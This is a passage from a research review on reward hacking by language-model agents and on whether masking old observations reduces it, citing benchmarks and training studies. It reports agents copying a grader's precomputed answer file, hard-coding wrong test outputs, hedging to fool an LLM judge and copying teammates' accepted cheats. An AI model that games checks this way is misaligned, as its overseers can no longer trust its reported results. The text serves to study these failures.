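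Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that agents exploited shortcuts more often when tasks were harder. The benchmark consists of multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data and searching logs, in which the agent can find shortcuts. Thaman made a harder version of each task without changing the available shortcuts. The median number of tool calls in successful runs that used no shortcuts rose from 12 to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 13.9% to 22.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

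A short window could make the task harder to do honestly in much the same way, since the agent would have to repeat searches whose results it had lost. This is a real-world counterpart to the earlier example, in which the short-window agent copied an irrelevant bit because it lacked the information to earn more reward honestly. Nobody has tested whether the added difficulty raises the exploit rate.

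Thaman also found that agents cheated more in longer chains of jobs, with a sharp rise at the fifth step. Thaman attributes this to the fifth step being the first where the agent can't check for itself whether honest work has succeeded. That is a better explanation than the longer histories that longer chains produce.

SpecBench includes one comparison that partly varies the agent's history. A search program called AIDE builds a tree of attempted solutions and shows the agent only the attempts that led to the current one, while two other methods refine a single chain. Among the coding agents tested, AIDE produced the best hidden-test scores with Codex and the largest gap with OpenCode, while the choice of method made almost no difference with Claude Code. The methods also differ in which attempts they keep, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of history. In the compiler case, for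 example, AIDE discarded an earlier attempt, a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, for the lookup table because the table scored higher on the visible tests. It would have done so whatever history the agent saw.

### How much memory an exploit needs

Current agents exploit flawed rewards often enough to study, though the rate depends heavily on the task. Thaman's rates ranged from 0% to 13.9% on the standard jobs. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted a shortcut in every task, and agents exploited it in 57.1% of runs, as judged by two language models. Claude Opus 4.6 did so most often, in 76.1% of its runs, and Kimi K2.5 least often, in 20.8%. Telling the agents to avoid such shortcuts lowered the average rate by only 6.2 percentage points. Neither study includes the newest models.

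Restricting an agent's history can remove only exploits that depend on the withheld observations, so its effect depends on how long the agent must remember an observation to exploit the reward. None of these studies measured that, but we can infer it from the exploits they describe.

| Exploit | What the agent uses | What it must remember |
|---|---|---|
| Going back and forth in Boat Race | Its position on the grid | Nothing |
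| Copying answers from an index file (Thaman) | A directory listing, then the file | One or two steps |
| Inventing results that pass a checker (Thaman) | The checker's code | What the checker looks for, until the report is written |
| Looking up a user's or device's past values (Prasad and colleagues) | The training data | Nothing, since it can reopen the file |
| Copying values from near-duplicate rows (Prasad and colleagues) | The training data | Nothing, since it can reopen the file |
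| Repeated scoring on random labels (Prasad and colleagues) | The public test score | Very little, if it saves its best attempt |

The index-file exploit shows that limiting an agent's observation window is a poorly targeted way to prevent reward exploitation. The task was to find certain records in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the directory, noticed a file of precomputed answers that the grader used, and copied them in two calls. A window short enough to prevent this would also make the honest search almost impossible.

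Hiding the file worked much better. Thaman combined tighter file access with stricter checks, which cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left the success rate almost unchanged, at 82.8% compared with 83.2%. Tighter file access alone cut exploits by about 37%. Like limiting the observation history, it restricts what the agent observes, but by content instead of age.

Prasad and colleagues planted shortcuts in the data. In one task, many rows come from the same user or device, and each source has its own fixed offset that an agent can't infer from the other columns. An agent can learn the offset by averaging that source's values in the training data. This improves its score on the public test, which contains the same sources, but doesn't help on the hidden test, where all the sources are new. Agents used this shortcut in 82.5% of runs and copied near-duplicate rows in 72.5%. Once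 an agent has written either shortcut into its program, the program applies it without the agent having to remember anything.

Of the tasks in these studies, the third comes closest to testing overfitting to random reward error. Every label is a coin flip, so no program can do better than 50% on new data, and any higher score on the public test is luck. The smallest version of that test has 20 rows, so if an agent tries 50 programs that guess at random, there is a 65% chance that at least one will get 15 or more rows right. The judges found exploitation in 16.3% of runs on this task.

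A short window would do little to prevent this kind of overfitting. The agent's instructions are to save each version that improves the score and undo each one that doesn't, so versions that score well by luck stay on disk even if the agent can't see any previous attempts. Allowing fewer scoring attempts or using a larger test set would address the cause. With 20,000 rows, the same 50 random programs would almost never exceed 52%.

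Agents trained with short windows can also learn to exploit the grader. In *MEMENTO*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about whole books with at most 20,000 tokens in its context. When the context filled up, the system cleared everything except the question, the instructions and the agent's own notes. Another language model set the reward by comparing each answer with the correct one.

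In early experiments, the agents frequently exploited this judge. Zhang and colleagues do not describe the exploits in detail, but they responded by screening answers for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length. An agent might hedge, for example, by naming two suspects when the question asks for one murderer. Hedging this way requires no memory of the book, and an agent with a short window has more reason to do it if it has forgotten a decisive clue.

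A version of the agent that worked in a single window also began to exploit the judge at one point in training, so the researchers tightened the limit on answer length. This shows that a small window is not enough to prevent exploitation. The researchers didn't compare exploitation across window lengths, so we don't know whether a long-context agent would have exploited the judge more or less often, or whether window length would have made any difference.

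### Faulty feedback in the conversation

The misleading signal can also be in the history itself, rather than in the grader or the data as in the cases above. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write a program, receive the result of one failed test, and revise the program over several turns. The researchers swapped the expected outputs of two tests to make some of the feedback wrong. For example, if the program must return the larger of two numbers, the tests should expect 5 for the pair 3 and 5, and 9 for the pair 2 and 9. After the swap, they expect 9 and 5, so a correct program fails both.

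All six models tested became less accurate after receiving faulty feedback, when they should have kept their correct programs. Some answers hard-coded the wrong output, while others changed the program's logic to fit it. For most of the models, the most common error was deciding that the problem meant something else. This is called in-context reward hacking, because the model changes its behaviour to satisfy a faulty signal during the conversation, without further training.

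Training made two smaller models more prone to this. Such errors rose from 229 to 855 for Qwen3 8B and from 61 to 196 for R1-Distill 8B, even though the training reward came from a separate set of hidden tests. This was probably because the feedback in training was nearly always right, so following it was rewarded. When Chen and colleagues added examples with swapped tests to the training data, the errors fell to 85 for Qwen3 8B and 119 for R1-Distill 8B. The Qwen3 model trained with these examples did slightly worse on a separate programming benchmark, perhaps because it had become less likely to accept correct feedback.

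A short observation window would probably not help here, because the faulty test is usually the newest observation. The window would drop it only after dropping the older tests the model might have used to recognize that it was wrong. GPT-5 already behaved somewhat like an agent with a short window, in that it tended to change its program to satisfy the latest test, then change it back when a correct test appeared.

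Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, by contrast, kept falling from turn to turn. Deleting old feedback might help such a model, but only if the system also discarded the damaged program and restarted from the original problem. Chen and colleagues didn't test either change. Their successful remedy kept the history intact and taught the models to question it.

### A teammate's cheat in the record

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) comes closer to testing what happens when an agent loses a misleading history. The agents, which ran on gpt-5.6-luna in most of the experiments, received programming problems in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer. Their instructions forbade special code to pass that test and told them to report any problem they couldn't solve as specified. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record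 of their teammates' code. After seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

If someone deletes the cheat before an agent reads the record, that agent is in the same position as one whose teammates never cheated. Another of Vaid's experiments shows how much this could reduce cheating. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when it contained none. The rates were 86% and 9% for gpt-4.1, and 58% and 17% for gpt-5.6-terra.

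Deleting a cheat after the agent has read it is a harder case, because the agent may already have copied it. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. When agents continued in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. In a separate experiment, a new agent worked on the second problem with only the first agent's written notes. The rates were then 39% and 32%, a difference of 7 percentage points instead of 38.

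Vaid's comparison is the best evidence in these studies that withholding history can reduce exploitation. Vaid trained none of the agents, so the result concerns truncating history at run time, not during training. The fresh agent lost the whole conversation, including its earlier decision to cheat, so the comparison does not show which part mattered. About a third of the agents cheated even without the bad example, and a fresh start did not change that.

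Some of that remaining cheating may come from the instructions, which a system normally keeps when it drops old observations. In one experiment, Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests. Of these agents, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given that sentence.

Agents can also copy cheats from their own history. When Vaid presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with 84 of 84 when it was presented as a teammate's. Marking a cheat as rejected gave only partial protection. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would work better.

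Deleting old messages regardless of their content could also remove useful warnings. When the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. A chat message from an honest teammate, pointing out the faulty test and the rule, cut this to 18 of 84. If the warning was older than the cheat, a short window would drop the warning first.

A short window can also fail if agents keep seeing new examples of cheating. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw only the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, because the neighbours of each agent that cheated saw its code in the next round. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

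The effect of withholding the record also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so withholding the record could not have raised its reporting rate. For models that do copy the cheat, a more precise test would continue the same conversation and mask only the teammate's code before the second problem. A comparison group would have the same amount of harmless text masked instead. If cheating fell only in the first group, the cause would be the removal of the bad example, not the shorter context.

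## Working language-model agents that drop old observations

Observation masking keeps the last K tool outputs in a language-model agent's context and replaces each older one with a placeholder, such as "Previous 8 lines omitted for brevity." The agent's reasoning and tool calls from every turn stay in place.

A masked history is therefore a state representation that includes everything the agent did and wrote, so it is not quite an observation window. Old observations survive only through the agent's own notes. An agent in the T-maze that wrote "the sign points north" at the start would still have that sentence at the junction, however small K was. Many working agents can also repeat a tool call to get its output back.

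The usual reason for masking is to reduce cost, since the model processes the whole context at every turn. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) found that tool outputs made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of a software agent. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, 840 of them tool output, then over 50 turns the model processes about 1.2 million tokens with the full history and about 570,000 with K = 10.

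Most of the studies below mask old observations only at run time, so they can't show whether those observations would have misled the model during training.

### Half the cost for similar results

Lindenbauer and colleagues tested masking with K = 10 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from GitHub. They used SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and test code. They compared masking against keeping the full history and against summarisation, in which a language model condenses 21 old turns at a time and leaves the last ten intact.

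| Model | Solved: full history | Solved: masked | Solved: summarised | Cost per task: full history | Cost per task: masked | Cost per task: summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% | $1.12 | $0.55 | $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% | $0.51 | $0.46 | $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% | $1.29 | $0.61 | $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% | $0.41 | $0.18 | $0.24 |
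| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% | $0.56 | $0.24 | $0.25 |

Masking cut the cost by more than half in four of the five configurations. It saved less in the fifth, where the median run lasted only 15 turns and there was little to mask. The solve rates for masking and summarisation were within one point of each other in four configurations, and masking was five points ahead in the other. Summaries need extra model calls and can prolong a run. Gemini 2.5 Flash took 52 turns on average with summaries and 44 with masking, perhaps because a summary hides signs of failure that would otherwise make the agent stop.

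Lindenbauer and colleagues conclude that masking and summarisation both save money without significantly reducing performance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking was an exception in their results. It solved 4 percentage points fewer tasks with masking than with the full history (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8 points), and 9 points fewer with summarisation.

The right K also depends on the program around the model. In a small trial with another agent program, OpenHands, K = 10 did badly but K = 58 did about as well as summarisation. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that ten turns of OpenHands contain less useful information because it keeps failed tool calls in the history, while SWE-agent deletes some of them.

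### Which search agents gain from masking

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, tested masking on agents that answer difficult questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. They used nine models, with 4 to 284 billion parameters, and three retrievers, the programs that find documents for a query. BM25 matches keywords, Qwen3-Embedding-8B compares meanings, and AgentIR-4B was built for search agents. K was 5 throughout. Error messages stayed visible, and the agent could reopen a masked page without searching for it again. The table shows some of the results, along with one from GAIA, a test on the live web.

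| Retriever | Model | Correct: full history | Correct: masked | Change in points | Extra tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Qwen3.5-4B | 23.6% | 29.9% | +6.3 | 48.8 |
| BM25 | Qwen3.6-35B | 45.5% | 48.2% | +2.7 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | 46.1% | 55.7% | +9.6 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Qwen3.6-35B | 55.9% | 66.3% | +10.4 | 35.5 |
| AgentIR-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | 62.9% | 74.6% | +11.7 | 53.5 |
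| AgentIR-4B | Qwen3.6-35B | 72.5% | 76.2% | +3.7 | 21.4 |
| AgentIR-4B | GPT-OSS-120B | 79.4% | 79.5% | +0.1 | 68.7 |
| AgentIR-4B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max (284B) | 80.5% | 84.3% | +3.8 | 57.7 |
| AgentIR-4B | Tongyi-DeepResearch (30B) | 80.7% | 79.6% | −1.1 | 48.3 |
| Live web (GAIA) | GPT-OSS-120B | 72.8% | 68.0% | −4.8 | 0.0 |

The gain was largest for agents of moderate accuracy. The pattern also appears within a single model: Qwen3.6-35B gained 2.7 points with the weakest retriever, 10.4 with the middle one and 3.7 with the best. Zhang and colleagues explain that a weak retriever finds few documents containing the answer, so removing the others has limited benefit. A better retriever finds the evidence, but a mid-strength model has trouble picking it out of the context. A strong model can pick it out unaided, so masking mainly risks removing something it would have used.

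Masking can change many individual answers even when the net change is near zero. For Qwen3.5-35B, it corrected about three answers for each one it spoiled. For GPT-OSS-120B with the same retriever, it spoiled about as many as it corrected.

There is better evidence that strong models gain little than that they get worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Max started out nearly as accurate as Tongyi-DeepResearch but still gained 3.8 points. The GAIA scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 103, so the 4.8-point loss is probably five questions, which could easily be chance. On another live-web test, GPT-OSS-120B gained 8 points. Zhang and colleagues did not test any proprietary frontier models.

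### Distraction, lack of room or overfitting

This rise and fall has a different cause from the trade-off between asymptotic bias and overfitting, which it resembles. In the experiments of François-Lavet and colleagues, the best window length changed with the amount of training data. Here no learner fits a policy to the observations that masking removes, and each model has the same weights with and without masking. K is fixed, and the results vary with the skill of the model and the retriever.

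Zhang and colleagues' own explanation is closer to distraction. They measured attention, the weights that determine how strongly a model draws on each earlier part of its context. The agents' reasoning received 53.7% of the attention and tool outputs 25.6%, although tool outputs made up over 85% of the text. Most of the attention to tool outputs went to the latest ones, but 35% went to outputs from before the most recent tenth of the run. Masking therefore removes text that the model draws on only a little. Consistent with this, when the agents reopened a page, it was usually the latest or the very first.

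Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, also found that the effect depended on the model's skill, but they varied the detail in a single web page instead of the length of the history. Replacing a compact outline of the page with its full HTML raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 55.8% to 73.3% but lowered the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's from 46.4% to 27.6%. The smaller model more often tried to use page elements that did not exist. Again, the models were already trained, and no new learning was involved.

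Masking also leaves the agent room in its context to keep working. In *Beyond Turn Limits*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-OSS-120B on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, with three context limits. With the full history, it answered 9.0% correctly at 32,000 tokens, 23.7% at 64,000 and 30.3% at 128,000. With masking, it answered 33.3% correctly at every limit. The advantage of masking shrank from 24 points to 3 as the limit rose, but it should have persisted if distraction were the main problem. The unmasked agent was mostly running out of room. Even at 128,000 tokens, most of its failures came when it reached the limit, so lack of room may explain part of the remaining gap too.

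Overfitting could still contribute indirectly. A model might be easily distracted because its training rewarded attention to irrelevant text, and masking would then help by removing some of that text. Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.6-35B have the same architecture and size but gained 11.7 and 3.7 points from masking with the same retriever, so training affects how much masking helps. Attributing the difference to overfitting would require training the same model on different amounts of data and then masking its history.

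### Web agents with no history at all

A run-time restriction can also be too severe. Enomoto and colleagues gave web agents the current page and 0, 4 or 9 past observations. The 330 tasks were routine office jobs, such as ordering an item or filling in a form, each with a limit of 15 steps. All nine model settings did better with four past observations than with none, by 3.8 points on average. Going from four to nine added 0.4 points on average, and two settings did worse.

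Gemini 2.5 Flash with a small reasoning budget gained the most, rising from 28.5% to 39.4%. Agents with some history generally repeated their previous action less often, and agents that repeated themselves less tended to succeed more. As in Ghosh's guessing game, a little history lets an agent avoid repeating a mistake, such as clicking a dead button again, because it can see that the last click changed nothing.

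These results don't conflict with the gains from masking, because K = 5 or K = 10 would preserve most or all of the useful history in such short tasks. Enomoto and colleagues also replaced the nine full observations with only the changes from one page to the next. This reduced the input from about 39,000 tokens to 14,000 for GPT-5.1, and eight of the nine settings still did better than with no history.

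### How agents recover what they lose

An agent that loses part of its history may complete as many tasks as before only because it does more work. Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, examined this in 9,400 runs of two software agents on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all with the same model. They deleted 25% to 100% of the reasoning, tool outputs or both, either immediately or after two turns.

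With the delay, 37 of 42 evaluations showed no statistically significant drop in tasks solved, but 21 had significantly longer runs. The table shows the most extreme deletions. Changes in run length are changes in the median.

| Deleted after two turns | Mini-SWE-agent: tasks solved | Mini-SWE-agent: run length | Trae agent: tasks solved | Trae agent: run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.6 | | 74.6 | |
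| All reasoning | 74 | +11% | 72 | −4% |
| All tool outputs | 69 | +19% | 70 | +73% |
| Both, and the tool calls | 59 | +98% | 43 | Reached the 200-turn limit |

Removing either the reasoning or the tool outputs had little effect on the number of tasks solved, but removing both reduced it substantially. The two kinds of text evidently carry some of the same information, which helps explain why masking works as well as it does. Reasoning is much shorter than tool output, though, so removing it is a smaller change.

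Performance may have dropped even where the drop was not statistically significant, because a loss of four or five tasks out of 100 is hard to distinguish from chance. Of the 14 delayed evaluations that deleted only tool outputs, 13 solved fewer tasks than the average run with the full history.

The runs were longer partly because agents reread files. In many of the tests, the program chose at random which outputs to delete, so Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues could compare deleted outputs with similar ones that remained. Agents fetched the deleted outputs again 1.5 to 5 times as often as the others. In the most extreme delayed test, the share of reads that repeated earlier reads was 7.5 times its normal level. Even agents with their full history typically went back 6 to 12 turns when they reread something, and the delay protected only two turns.

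When the program deleted tool outputs before the agent could see them, Trae agent solved no tasks. Mini-SWE-agent still solved 14 without seeing the contents of any file. The issue descriptions may have been enough in some cases, but the fixes are public, and the model may have memorised them from its training data. If it did, deleting observations at run time cannot remove what it learned.

### Why fewer tokens can cost more

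Masking reduces the number of tokens but can raise the bill because of prefix caching. When a new request begins with the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse its stored calculations and charge less for that part, often a tenth of the normal price. Replacing an old tool output changes the text partway through, so everything after that point is charged at full price again.

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, give a rule for when a deletion pays for itself if the agent's actions stay the same:

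R · c · B > (1 − c) · S

R is the number of requests still to come, c is the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price, B is the number of tokens deleted, and S is the number of tokens that follow the deleted ones. If the program deletes 1,000 tokens that have 5,000 after them, and c is 0.1, the agent saves the equivalent of 100 full-price tokens on each later request but pays for the equivalent of 4,500 once. It therefore needs 45 more requests to break even. Ordinary masking deletes more tokens at nearly every turn.

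Yang and colleagues tested the setting that Lindenbauer and colleagues recommend, K = 10, on 201 software tasks. With no discount for cached tokens, masking lowered costs by 19% for one model and 25% for another. With cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price, the same runs cost 116% and 87% more than runs with the full history. The number of issues resolved hardly changed.

In the study by Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues, 26 of the 42 delayed evaluations were cheaper when every input token had the same price. When cached tokens cost a tenth as much, none was cheaper and 26 were significantly more expensive, though not the same 26. Both research groups assume that the cache always keeps the matching text until the next request. In *The Complexity Trap*, Google's actual charges for Gemini fell by more than half, so the added cost may be smaller in practice with some providers.

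Masking less often avoids much of the penalty. Yang and colleagues tried waiting until the rule predicted a saving, then masking all the old outputs at once. With cached tokens priced at a tenth of the usual rate, this cost only 2 to 3% more than keeping the full history. In SWE-agent it would have saved money if the agent's behavior had not changed, but the average run grew from 92 steps to 116 and the total cost rose by 9.6%. The main exception was GLM-4.7-Flash, where the cost fell by 13% because runs averaged 171 steps, which left more requests over which to recover the cost of each deletion.

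The agent can also choose what to drop. In Franke (2026), *Agent-Controlled Forgetting for Tool-Using Agents*, the model replaces tool results it no longer needs with short notes, and it can recover the originals from an archive. This lowered the estimated cost from $4.38 to between $1.28 and $1.44 on a debugging job full of irrelevant data followed by a second task. It saved nothing on an application-development task. Each comparison used a single run, so the size of the saving is uncertain.

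### Agents trained on masked histories

Masking at run time doesn't change what a model has learned, so a preference for long answers or for special code that passes a visible test would remain. Masking can also create a mismatch, because an agent trained on full histories has never seen the placeholders. Two of the models Zhang and colleagues tested, OpenResearcher and Tongyi-DeepResearch, were developed specifically for search. With the best retriever, one gained only 2.6 points from masking and the other lost 1.1. If they were trained on unmasked searches, the mismatch could be part of the reason, though both were also fairly accurate to begin with.

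Tang and colleagues designed their training to avoid this mismatch. Their agent, DeepMiner, masks old outputs whenever five have accumulated. They split each training run into several sequences, each showing the context as the agent would have seen it at that stage, and trained on every response once. Reinforcement learning with this setup raised DeepMiner's BrowseComp score from 21.2% to 33.5%. This shows that an agent can learn well with masked histories, but they did not train a matching agent on full histories.

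In *LexiHorizon*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained two 9-billion-parameter search agents by reinforcement learning, one with K = 5 and the other with its full history but otherwise the same settings. Each then ran under the conditions it had trained in.

| Test | Before training | Trained with full history | Trained with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBench | 51.1% | 49.6% | 59.8% |
| WebWalkerQA | 32.0% | 30.0% | 35.9% |
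| BrowseComp-ZH | 36.4% | 31.6% | 38.5% |

The masked agent did better on all three tests, but not because it overfitted less. Its training reward rose steadily, while the full-history agent's stayed almost flat, so the full-history agent had learned little. Yuan and Xie saw a similar difference when they trained puzzle-solving models on the current board instead of the full record. *Agent-R1* (2025) reports that a sliding window also worked better than the full history or summaries when a small model trained on school mathematics problems, and attributes this to a cleaner learning signal.

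The search agent lost some information to masking. Nong and colleagues found 55 runs in which a deleted output contained evidence for the answer. The agent had recorded that evidence in its reasoning in 44 of them. In the other 11, it had not, and all of these runs had more than 40 tool calls. Among runs of that length, the agent recorded the evidence only about two-thirds of the time. More training data would not necessarily remove this loss, although an agent could learn to take better notes.

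The comparison still combines two effects, because the masked agent had a shorter context both in training and in use. Running each trained agent with and without masking would separate them. If the full-history agent matched the masked agent as soon as its old outputs were masked, the benefit would come from the shorter context in use rather than from what the masked agent had learned in training.

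The reward in this experiment was a proxy. A language model graded the answers, and any answer that received credit earned a bonus of up to 15% for tool calls. The masked agent made 54.9 calls per run on average and the full-history agent 29.5. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls, so most of the masked agent's additional calls did not increase it, and that agent's better test scores suggest that the extra searching was useful. Nong and colleagues did not vary the grader's errors or check whether either agent had learned to exploit them. The MEMENTO agents did learn to exploit their grader, despite training with a small context.
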